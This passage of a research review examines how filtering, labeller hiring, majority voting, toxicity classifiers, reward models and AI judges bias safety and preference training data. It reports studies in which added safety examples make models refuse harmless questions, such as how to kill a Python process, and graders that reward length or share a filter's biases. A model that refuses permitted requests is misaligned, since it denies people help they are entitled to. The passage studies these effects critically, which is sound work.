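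Close pairs also seem to contain more errors. A reward model that Qi and colleagues trained on the 10 percent of the SHP dataset with the smallest gaps scored 70.6 percent on a standard benchmark, while one trained on the smallest 5 percent scored 62.8 percent. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, since 5 percent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and training on fewer than 8,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset gave a score of 75.9 percent. The smallest gaps are negative, so the smallest 5 percent contains the pairs in which the selector model rates the rejected response furthest above the preferred one. Many of those labels may be wrong, but confirming this would require a comparison with a model trained on a random 5 percent.

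Keeping the middle range is no safeguard against a bias in the validation set. Zhang and colleagues reversed up to 40 percent of their validation labels at random, and Llama-3.1-8B still did better with the filtered data than with all the data. Their mathematical argument also assumes random error. They write a pair's measured influence as its true influence plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the pair. The correlation between true and measured influence is then

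ρ = √(σ² / (σ² + τ²))

where σ is the spread of the true values and τ the spread of the errors. If the two are equal, ρ is about 0.71, and the highest and lowest scores become unreliable. A preference for length would instead push the error in the same direction for every pair in which the longer answer won. A harmful pair of this kind with a true influence of −1 could gain 1 point, land in the middle and stay in the dataset. The validation pairs came from the same GPT-4-labelled dataset as the training pairs, so they probably share such biases.

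### Safety examples chosen by behaviour and topic

Margins apply only to preference pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, developers select individual answers, and their choice may matter most when they can include only a few safety examples. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which examples best limit a model's loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions and added 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

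The classifier WildGuard sorted the pool into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. In a trial with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. Pham and colleagues then chose refusals from a range of harm categories. One method took equal numbers at random from each category, and another took the refusals most similar to reference examples of that category from another dataset. The table gives the trained models' average harm scores, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

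| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals, equal numbers per category | Refusals most similar to reference examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The paper's main result, a 41 percent reduction in harmfulness, matches the fall in score from 2.37 to 1.39 with 100 added examples. The abstract gives the added data as 0.05 percent, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5 percent. Adding 100 randomly chosen examples reduced the score by 22 percent, so careful selection accounts for a little under half of the total reduction. The 1.39 comes from a single selection, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples. Results for the method that takes equal numbers from each category are more dependable because they are averages over repeated random draws. That method reduced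 the score by 33 percent with 100 examples.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that adding too many safety examples to the training data makes a model refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Pham and colleagues confirmed this on XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Needless refusals rose with the number of added safety examples under all four selection methods they compared.

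Better selection can reduce needless refusals by letting the developer stop adding examples sooner. With 150 refusals spread over the categories, the harm score was 1.19. A random selection would need about 200 examples to reach the same score, based on interpolation between the published figures. By 1,000 examples, the advantage has almost disappeared and needless refusals have become more common.

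But a model trained only on refusals doesn't learn when to stop refusing. It would also need examples where the question sounds dangerous but the right response is to help, such as the careful answer about paracetamol. Reflection AI's filter against needless refusals and the self-generated refusals in the *Index SLM Technical Report* are other ways to limit the problem by choosing different examples.

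WildGuard both selected the refusals and counted the models' refusals on XSTest. If it fails to recognise an evasive answer, such as the long lecture on liver health, as a refusal, both the filter and the test will miss that behaviour. Pham and colleagues also measured helpfulness with a reward model and found that scores stayed stable whichever type of example they added, including refusals of harmless requests. That test used ordinary instructions as prompts, so a model could do well on it and still refuse the nurse's question.

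The pool of safety examples and the model that assigned the harm scores both came from Bianchi and colleagues' project, but a separate judge gave similar results. With 150 examples, attacks succeeded 27 percent of the time after random selection and 20 percent after selecting refusals evenly across categories.

### When the grader resembles the filter

Suppose training on filtered data makes a model's answers longer and 0.3 points worse. A grader that adds 0.5 points for the extra length will score them 0.2 points higher. If the filter also favors longer answers, it will tend to select the data that produce this false improvement. A larger experiment will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

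Arif and colleagues used Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, both to select preference pairs for their safety patches and to grade the patched models. For Llama 2 7B, the share of test prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts fell from 99.2 to 12.5 percent, compared with 46.7 percent for the safer model that supplied the chosen answers. The patched model may be less toxic than that safer model because it was trained on the lowest-scoring of 25 replies to each prompt. But choosing the lowest score also favours replies that the scorer wrongly rates as harmless. If the scorer rates any mention of a minority group as slightly toxic, the patch could teach the model to avoid the subject, which would count as an improvement under the same scorer.

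One of their own experiments shows that such a score can be misleading. A patch trained only to reduce gender bias lowered the toxic rate on another set of prompts from 100 percent to zero, but it also made the text highly repetitive, raising the measure of repeated three-word sequences from 0.04 to 0.58. Arif and colleagues rightly did not count this as a safety gain. They caught the problem by measuring repetition separately, but a model that politely avoided discussing certain groups might pass that check.

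The other experiments also used the same tools to select pairs and evaluate results. They used gender-bias scores for both steps, and they used LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, both to choose the pairs for harmful requests and to count the successful attacks. The main comparisons also lack a patch trained on unfiltered pairs, so they can't show how much the margin and the limit on harmful winners contributed.

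A similar problem affects *Users as Annotators* (2025), which filters people instead of pairs. The method shows each user answers from two models of different quality and estimates the user's attentiveness from their choices. Keeping the 80 percent of users ranked most attentive raised the trained model's average reward by more than 10 percent. But a reward model simulated the users, so attentive users were defined as those who followed its scores, and the others added noise.

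The simulation doesn't show how the filter treats real people who pay close attention but disagree with the reward model. A nurse who prefers short, direct answers about doses might often choose the weaker model's reply and so look inattentive. If the reward model favours long answers, removing her labels would raise the average reward even if short answers would serve patients better. The simulation also can't show whether a user's attention changes with the topic, or whether the remaining 80 percent share a bias.

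## Studies of how labellers differ and what majority voting removes

A developer can lose the nurse's judgement before any automatic filter runs, either by not hiring her as a labeller or by letting other labellers outvote her. Hiring and voting are therefore filters too. They are harder to check than a reward margin because a published dataset rarely shows whom the developer turned away or how the labellers voted.

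### Hiring for agreement

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors for InstructGPT partly based on how often they agreed with the researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with the researchers. They also wrote sample answers, with a cutoff score of 6 out of 7.

A test like this catches careless applicants, but it can also reject careful ones. Suppose 70 of 100 test items are easy and 30 are contested. An applicant who matches the researchers on 95 percent of the easy items and half of the contested ones scores 81.5 percent and passes. Another applicant does equally well on the easy items but matches the researchers on only a fifth of the contested ones, because they have a different view of medical risk. This applicant scores 72.5 percent and fails, as would a careless applicant who made random errors on more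 than a quarter of all the items.

OpenAI also monitored labeller agreement in other projects. For *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, OpenAI gave applicants a paid trial and had all labellers complete about 100 comparisons that the researchers had also judged. Labellers agreed with the researchers 74 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of the data, so one person's habits could affect it considerably. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI gave about 5 percent of the tasks to ten labellers each and used their agreement on rankings as one quality check.

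Less is known about practice since then. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen). The companies mostly explained what they asked labellers to do, but gave few details of how they chose and trained them, how labellers' backgrounds might affect the data, or how the data was filtered. It is therefore unclear how many still screen for agreement with their own staff.

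*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and found that labellers were commonly chosen for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others. It also reports that workers in insecure jobs tend to give the answer they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. Labellers increasingly check a model's label instead of producing their own, and they are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. High agreement in a recent dataset is therefore weak evidence that the labellers shared a view.

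Changing the labellers can change many labels without visibly affecting a summary score. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, yet they ranked the six models identically. This result depends on the small number of models. The paper estimates that the same disagreement would alter a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so a matching ranking should give a developer little reassurance.

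### Five votes, one label

Suppose five labellers judge two pairs of responses about paracetamol. In the first pair, they prefer the careful answer, A, to the one-sentence refusal by 3 votes to 2. In the second, they prefer A to the bare number by 5 to 0. A majority vote records both results the same way, with A as the chosen answer. If the developer instead requires at least four of the five to agree, it drops the first pair, which contains the only evidence about whether to refuse.

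Over many pairs, such rules change the preference a reward model learns. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to the refusal, the rest prefer the refusal, and the developer draws five labellers at random for each such pair. The last column below is the score difference that fits the resulting labels under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Rule | Pairs kept (%) | Labels that favour A (%) | Learned score difference |
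|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all five labels | 100 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 100 | 68 | 0.77 |
| At least four of five agree | 42 | 79 | 1.35 |
| All five agree | 9 | 88 | 2.03 |

The 40 percent who prefer a refusal supply only 12 percent of the labels under the strictest rule, and the reward model learns a preference five times as strong as the one people hold. The Skywork team prioritised uncontroversial pairs, which probably had a similar effect. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) distinguishes rules that exclude a minority view, such as majority voting, from rules that only weaken it, such as averaging.

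Each stricter rule in the table makes the labels more accurate if the 40 percent are simply mistaken, but the votes don't show whether they are. Most published datasets leave out the individual votes. *Whose Gold?* reports an attempt to repeat its analysis on HelpSteer2, which had only merged scores and no labeller identifiers.

### The study of 1,095 participants

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of rules for merging labellers' ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts on gender-related subjects. A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes under instructions such as "answer as someone who believes in patriarchy". Participants rated each answer for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness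 on a five-point scale, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. About three people rated each answer, and on average their ratings differed 85 percent of the time.

Some of the differences followed social groups. Men had 18 percent lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If 40 percent of women called an answer toxic, about 35 percent of men would. Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals. Toxicity ratings did not differ significantly by political orientation or ethnicity.

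Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. All seven were variants without the usual safety restrictions. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers pooled the results over the seven models. Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on the same number of men's ratings. The rule for merging ratings made a larger difference:

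| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One labeller's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information that majority voting suppresses.

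The second row of the table complicates that conclusion, because averaging also leaves a single rating for each answer but did almost as well as keeping them all. Majority voting probably did worse because it works badly with three people and five options. If three labellers respond to the claim that an answer is toxic with "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", no rating is the most common, and the study's rule picks one at random. The average comes out as "agree". When there are only two labellers, any disagreement is a tie. With so many ties, majority voting resembles taking one person's rating, and the two methods gave similar results. Part of the 53 percent may therefore come from losing information about degree, and the figure may not apply to preference pairs, where five labellers choosing between two answers can't tie.

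The amount of data also varied, from 5,475 toxicity ratings when all were kept to at most 1,761 after merging and roughly 260 when unanimity was required. The small sample could account for much of the poor result with unanimous ratings, and a comparison with a random sample of the same size would have shown how much. Sample size can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both leave one rating per answer.

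The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22 percent more than training on binary ones (0.242 against 0.198), but nobody in the study used a binary scale. Ali and colleagues created the binary ratings by converting the five-point ratings and dropping the neutral ones. The binary version therefore contained less data, and people given only two options might have answered differently.

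Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that the models treat a minority view more fairly. GPT-4o-mini scores answers by a single standard, which agreed with two human experts 85 percent of the time on a sample of 50 answers. Its scores can't show whether the models moved closer to the people a majority would have outvoted, some of whom had found the answers harmless. The study also didn't measure needless refusals, and a model that politely refused everything would score close to zero for toxicity. Emotional awareness rose by 0.068 after training on the toxicity ratings, which is some sign that the models had not just stopped engaging.

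The study's own recruitment supports filtering out some labellers. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of the people they had recruited, including those who failed attention checks, finished in under five minutes or gave the same rating on every dimension. "All ratings" therefore means all ratings from people who passed these checks for carelessness.

### Working out each labeller's rules

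Three ratings per answer are too few to show why people disagree. For each of 350 conversations in DICES, a public dataset in which users try to provoke a chatbot, 123 people judged whether the chatbot's response was safe, giving 43,050 judgements. Safety experts also supplied reference labels.

Oesterling and colleagues used these judgements to build Annotator Policy Models, which infer the rules each labeller seems to follow. A language model first checks each conversation for a list of concepts, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". An algorithm then searches for a short set of rules that reproduces one labeller's judgements. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a conversation counts as unsafe if any rule applies. A labeller who objected to answer A in the paracetamol example might have the rule "mentions a dose AND user may be in distress".

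The method saves labellers the work of explaining their judgements, and people's explanations of their own reasoning are often unreliable. In tests on labels from five AI judges, the inferred rules were approximate, predicting between 71 and 83 percent of judgements. When the researchers told one judge to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules reflected the difference.

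Comparing individual labellers' rules with rules inferred from the expert labels showed some causes of disagreement. Some people misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these responses safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objections have merit, because the policy didn't say whether deflection was enough.

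Other differences seemed to reflect labellers' values and were linked to their social groups. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly, then changes the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older labellers were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. Labellers with a college education judged this answer unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe.

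To find out what majority voting erases, the researchers compared each group's rules with rules inferred from the overall majority. The measure is

share explained = disagreements that only the group's own rules pick out / all disagreements

where a disagreement is a conversation that the group calls unsafe and the majority calls safe. If there are 20 of these and the group's distinctive rules pick out 12, the share is 0.6. Most groups had such rules, so a model trained on majority labels would not learn what they objected to. The rules explained least for Gen Z, women, white people and people with a college degree, who were the largest groups in their categories. The erased judgements that the method could explain thus came mainly from smaller groups, which in this dataset included men.

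Men were among the outvoted groups, which shows that the result of a majority vote depends heavily on who is recruited. The vote represents the majority of the people hired, who may be a minority of the population or of the people affected by the model's answers. Developers who screen labellers for agreement also shape that majority before anyone votes.

The method's rules can only supply reasons to call something unsafe, so they can't represent a group that would accept what the majority rejects, such as nurses who want dose information. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts, but this remedy has the same limitation. If five groups each flag a different 5 percent of harmless questions, the combined rules flag 25 percent of them. A developer who filtered training data this way would make the model more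 likely to refuse.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences between groups in ratings of generated images. For its DIVE dataset, 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity rated 1,000 images and their prompts for harm. The probability that a woman gave a higher score for personal harm than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black labeller gave a higher score than a white labeller was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. These differences are small, but they can change verdicts. Of the 450 images in the bias category, simulated five-person panels of South Asian, Latinx and Black labellers each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. The researchers had favoured images that earlier labellers disagreed on, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary material.

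DIVE also compared its participants with labellers trained in a safety policy, who missed many of the bias cases that the participants flagged. Rastogi and colleagues don't know the trained labellers' backgrounds, so they can't tell how much of the difference comes from the training and how much from who the labellers are.

A labeller's social group only roughly predicts their opinion. Ali and colleagues found that agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so one labeller from each group would not represent the groups. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead clusters labellers by how similarly they label. Models that predicted each cluster's labels separately captured labellers' perspectives better than a model trained on majority votes.

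### When dissent is a mistake

Some disagreement between labellers should be filtered out. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) review earlier work and list sloppy labelling, ambiguous items and missing information among the causes of disagreement. They note that these are hard to tell apart from real differences of perception, and cite a recommendation to use at least 12 to 15 labellers per item. If all labellers hold the same view but each errs at random one time in ten, at least two of five will dissent on about 8 percent of items. With 15 labellers, the same proportion (six or more) will dissent on only about 0.2 percent, so a split of that size is almost certainly not due to random error.

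Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined whether minority labels were valid points of view or noise in two datasets of social media posts labelled for sexism. An expert reviewed 100 posts with disagreement from each dataset and judged the minority label valid in 69 percent of cases in one and 76 percent in the other. GPT-3.5 agreed with the expert 87 percent of the time.

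A label counted as "valid" if someone could explain and justify it, which is a lower bar than being right. Valid disagreements didn't always reflect different values. In the second dataset, where labellers had to choose one of 11 types of sexism, most of them arose because a post fitted several types. Letting labellers choose more than one type would have settled many of these disagreements. Even so, the results suggest that treating all dissent as error would have discarded mostly defensible judgements in these datasets.

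Majority voting often removed labels for less obvious harms. Five subtle types, including backhanded compliments and support for mistreating individual women, made up 26 percent of minority labels, compared with 12 percent of expert labels and 11 percent of majority labels. Pandya and colleagues suggest that when a post contains both a slur and something subtler, most people label the slur.

But in the first dataset, which had a simple yes-or-no label, a model trained on minority labels predicted sexism much more often than the labels themselves did. Minority labels marked 34 percent of posts as sexist, and the model trained on them predicted sexism in 49 percent. Majority votes marked 31 percent as sexist, and the model trained on those predicted it in 28 percent. The published shares imply that dissenters reversed the majority almost equally in both directions, calling about 18 percent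 of posts sexist against the majority and about 16 percent not sexist. The dissenters were not simply more sensitive to sexism, and their labels gave the model a much less consistent pattern to learn. Pandya and colleagues don't recommend training on minority labels for general use. They advise removing noise first where labels are poor, and choosing a rule for merging labels that suits the purpose.

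A model trained on every label can still lose minority views. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) trained classifiers on HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hateful and offensive language. On posts where labellers disagreed, about 70 percent of predictions matched the majority and 30 percent matched any minority labeller. A model with a separate output for each labeller did no better on this measure. It averaged those outputs into a single verdict, which merged the views again.

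A language model that must choose one answer has the same problem. In the five-labeller example, a reward model trained on all the labels learns a score difference of 0.41, which matches the 60 to 40 split. If the two answers start out equally likely, optimization with β at 0.1 makes A about 58 times as likely as the refusal, so the refusal appears less than 2 percent of the time. The model reproduces the split only if β is 1. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes the general point that methods designed for diversity can still lose it if they finally select one target from several acceptable answers.

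### Fitting the remedy to the cause

If labellers have misunderstood the task, the developer should correct the instructions, retrain the labellers and relabel or drop their earlier work. Majority voting helps with isolated mistakes of this kind, but not with a misreading that most labellers share. Checking whether a labeller is consistent will catch inattention, but it could miss the people in DICES who judged the user instead of the chatbot, because they may have done so consistently. Inferred rules are more useful here because they can show that a labeller is answering a different question.

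When labellers disagree because the policy is unclear, the developer has to clarify the policy, write the decision down and relabel the affected examples. If the rules don't say whether changing the subject is a safe response, 15 more votes will only measure how people guess. Until the rules are clarified, the disputed examples are the most informative ones in the dataset, and filtering them out hides the gap in the rules. Villate-Castillo and colleagues describe a system that could serve as a model. It predicts both whether a post is toxic and how much people would disagree about it, and sends the post to a human moderator if the predicted disagreement is above an adjustable threshold.

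When labellers disagree because their values differ, more training or clearer wording won't produce agreement, and pressing them to conform would only hide the difference. A company still has to choose what its model does when someone asks how many paracetamol tablets damage the liver. It can defensibly overrule either the 40 percent who want a refusal or the 60 percent who don't, as long as it decides this by policy instead of leaving it to whichever labellers it happened to hire. The right choice may also vary with the setting. Pandya and colleagues contrast a live stream that tolerates no sexism, where a single objection might be enough to justify action, with a large social network that wants most users to agree before it acts.

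The causes can overlap. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values, so a dispute over wording may be a dispute over what counts as harm. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that labellers exchange their reasons as well as their verdicts, and argue that disagreement is useful on factual questions too. For example, the labeller who voted against answer A might know that people in despair often ask about doses in neutral language. The developer could check this factual claim and use it to improve the answer, but a record of a 3 to 2 vote doesn't include it.

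## Audits of automatic filters and AI judges

Labellers judge only a small part of the data that developers filter. Classifiers, reward models and AI judges handle the rest, and most of them were trained on human labels. Early audits of toxicity classifiers, which score how offensive a text is, covered identity terms such as "woman" or "atheist", and a 2019 audit covered dialect.

### How a labeller's error reaches the model

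Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets, about 125,000 in all, that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Labellers had marked tweets as offensive more often when the signs of the dialect were stronger (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection). Some of the words involved are harmless among speakers of the dialect, but crowdworkers often don't know that.

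The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier flagged 46.3 percent of the African American English tweets that labellers had not marked as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of such tweets in white-aligned English. The second classifier's corresponding figures for the label "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 percent. These errors are measured against the original labels, so they are in addition to any mistakes the labellers made.

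Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem, because in the first collection it was higher for African American English (94.3 percent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 percent). Those figures imply that labellers had marked at least 87 percent of the tweets in African American English as offensive, so a classifier could agree with them most of the time by flagging nearly all of those tweets.

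Sap and colleagues had new workers judge whether a sample of the tweets could offend someone. Workers given no extra information said yes in 42.5 percent of their judgements on African American English tweets, compared with 33.1 percent for workers told the likely dialect. Even the lower figure is a doubtful standard for correct labels, because three quarters of the workers were white and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

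Filtering with the first classifier would reduce the share of African American English in the training data. If a developer used it to filter 10,000 harmless answers, 1,000 of them in the dialect, about 537 of the dialect answers and 8,190 of the others would remain at these error rates. The dialect's share would fall from 10 to 6.2 percent. The effect on preference data is more direct. If the classifier picks the safer of two equally harmless answers, it will reject the one in dialect more often, and DPO will train the model away from the rejected answers. Changing the threshold may not help much. In *How AI Fails*, a 2025 demonstration with another toxicity model, harmless African American English had the higher rate of false alarms at almost every threshold.

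Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, showed that the error carries over to the language model itself. They used four methods to make GPT-2 less toxic and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. Steering the model with a toxicity classifier as it writes raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. With another method at its strongest setting, perplexity on African American English was almost 400 times that on white-aligned English, compared with about three times for the original model. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' writing lower when the prompt was in African American English.

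Only one of the four methods, fine-tuning on comments labelled as nontoxic, resembles the filtering of fine-tuning data. The others act mainly while the model generates text. Before training, Xu and colleagues removed the comments that between 10 and 50 percent of labellers called toxic. The bias remained, as one would expect if the labellers shared it. But Xu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-2, not with a copy trained on unfiltered comments. Online comments may resemble tweets in white-aligned English more than tweets in African American English, so some of the damage could come from training on online comments at all rather than from filtering them.

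### Which groups current filters flag

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for pretraining data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. They ran all seven on web sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged.

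| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock (list of sexual words) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase (list of slurs) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| DOLMA (toxicity classifier) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT (abuse classifier) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
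| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The word list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often, while the two classifiers hardly distinguished between the groups. The widest gap was between regions. Llama Guard flagged 95.9 percent of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, 26.2 percent of those that mentioned people from other regions, and 6.5 percent of those that mentioned Western Europeans.

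None of these figures is an error rate. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3 percent of the Central American sentences, so many of them probably came from sexual content, and some of the flags may be correct. The rates are also hard to compare between groups, because Stranisci and colleagues describe the sample as sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Suppose a word list flags 10 of 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a second filter flags another 10 about the first group only. Among the flagged sentences, the word list's rate is 50 percent for the first group and 100 percent for the second, although it flagged the same share of all sentences about each group. The published figures also don't quite fit the description of the sample. The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77 percent, but they should add up to at least 100 if every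 sentence was flagged by at least one filter.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter flagged and 91.3 percent of those that a guardrail flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence describing how to examine a wart, but DOLMA flagged it. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the figures can't be applied to the web as a whole. The paper also reports the figures by system, not by group, so it's unclear whether the extra flags for transgender people and women were mistakes.

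The results for the four filters apply mainly to pretraining. The guardrail results are more relevant to safety training, because developers also use guardrails to choose training examples, as Pham and colleagues did with WildGuard and Arif and colleagues did with LlamaGuard-3. But isolated sentences from the web are unlike the requests and answers in fine-tuning data, so the gaps could be much larger or smaller there.

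### When one tool filters the data and grades the model

Perspective API is a free toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. In an example from Sap and colleagues, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95 percent. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Researchers used it to filter training text in 29 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

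An evaluation is circular when the tool that measures a model's toxicity also filtered its training data. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 46 percent of harmless answers in a dialect and 9 percent of other harmless answers. A model that writes only harmless answers, a fifth of them in the dialect, gets a toxicity rate of 16.4 percent. The developer then filters the training data with the tool, and the retrained model uses the dialect in only a twentieth of its answers. Its measured toxicity is 10.9 percent, about a third lower, even though neither model wrote anything toxic.

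Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop for classifiers and for methods that steer a model's output. Researchers took training labels from Perspective's scores and then graded the resulting systems with Perspective, or with benchmarks it had labelled. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this amplifies errors, but they rely on documented cases and do not measure how much any bias grew. Most of the filtering they discuss is of pretraining data, but the toxicity patches of Arif and colleagues, described earlier, have the same weakness in preference training.

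Outsiders can measure the biases of Jigsaw's Perspective API but can't trace them to a cause, because Jigsaw did not document who its labellers were. After Jigsaw closes the service on 31 December 2026, they won't be able to measure them either, although Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity will remain in use, because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published.

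### Reward models and dialect

Dialect bias in a reward model directly affects preference training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 preference pairs, first in the original English and then in a rule-based translation into African American English. All 17 picked the correct answer less often in the translated version, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

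The reward models' average accuracy was about 78 percent on the original English pairs and 74 percent on those translated into the dialect. A developer who dropped every pair in which the reward model disagreed with the label would therefore lose about 22 of every 100 correctly labelled pairs in the original English and 26 in the dialect. Translation sometimes reversed which response scored higher, an answer or a refusal. For a question about where to have a sick dog put down, one reward model scored a sympathetic answer higher in the original English and a flat refusal higher in the dialect.

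The models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals, even when the question was in African American English. The translation may explain part of this. It spells "the" as "deh" and "remember" as "rememba", and speakers had rated the naturalness of such spellings at only 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs with human-written texts, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect and two showed no significant difference. But those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which are rare in reward models' training data.

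The right score is also unclear. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Reference labels from those speakers might therefore favour standard answers too. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because both answers in each pair were in the same dialect, so the choice between them should not have changed.

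Later reward models show a weaker and less consistent pattern. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave ten of them the same reasoning problems in standard English and African American English, with the same correct answer to both versions. Eight scored one dialect significantly higher, but which one depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored higher in African American English. All the effects were small.

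Yang varied the question and kept the answer fixed, so the result matters only for some filters. If a question in dialect lowers the score of every answer to it by the same amount, the reward margin between two answers stays the same, and a filter based on that margin is unaffected. A filter with an absolute threshold, such as the LLM-jp-4 developers' rule that the chosen answer must score above 3, would drop more of the dialect questions.

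Filters based on gradient similarity could have a larger problem. Yang found that gradients for the same problem in the two dialects had an average cosine similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated texts in standard English. If its validation set is in standard English, such a filter might rank a relevant example in dialect below an irrelevant one in standard English. Nobody has yet tested this on an actual filter, and the gradients came from models that had not been fine-tuned.

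### Judges that favour related models

AI judges can also favour a model because of who wrote its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a small model on each set of answers, which gave every large model its own student, and then had the large models judge the students against each other. For two large models i and j, the leakage score is

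½ · [(W_i − A_i) / A_i + (W_j − A_j) / A_j]

where W_i is the win rate that model i gives its own student, and A_i is the average of the win rates that i and j give that student. If each judge gives its own student 60 percent of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40 percent, both averages are 50 and the score is 20 percent.

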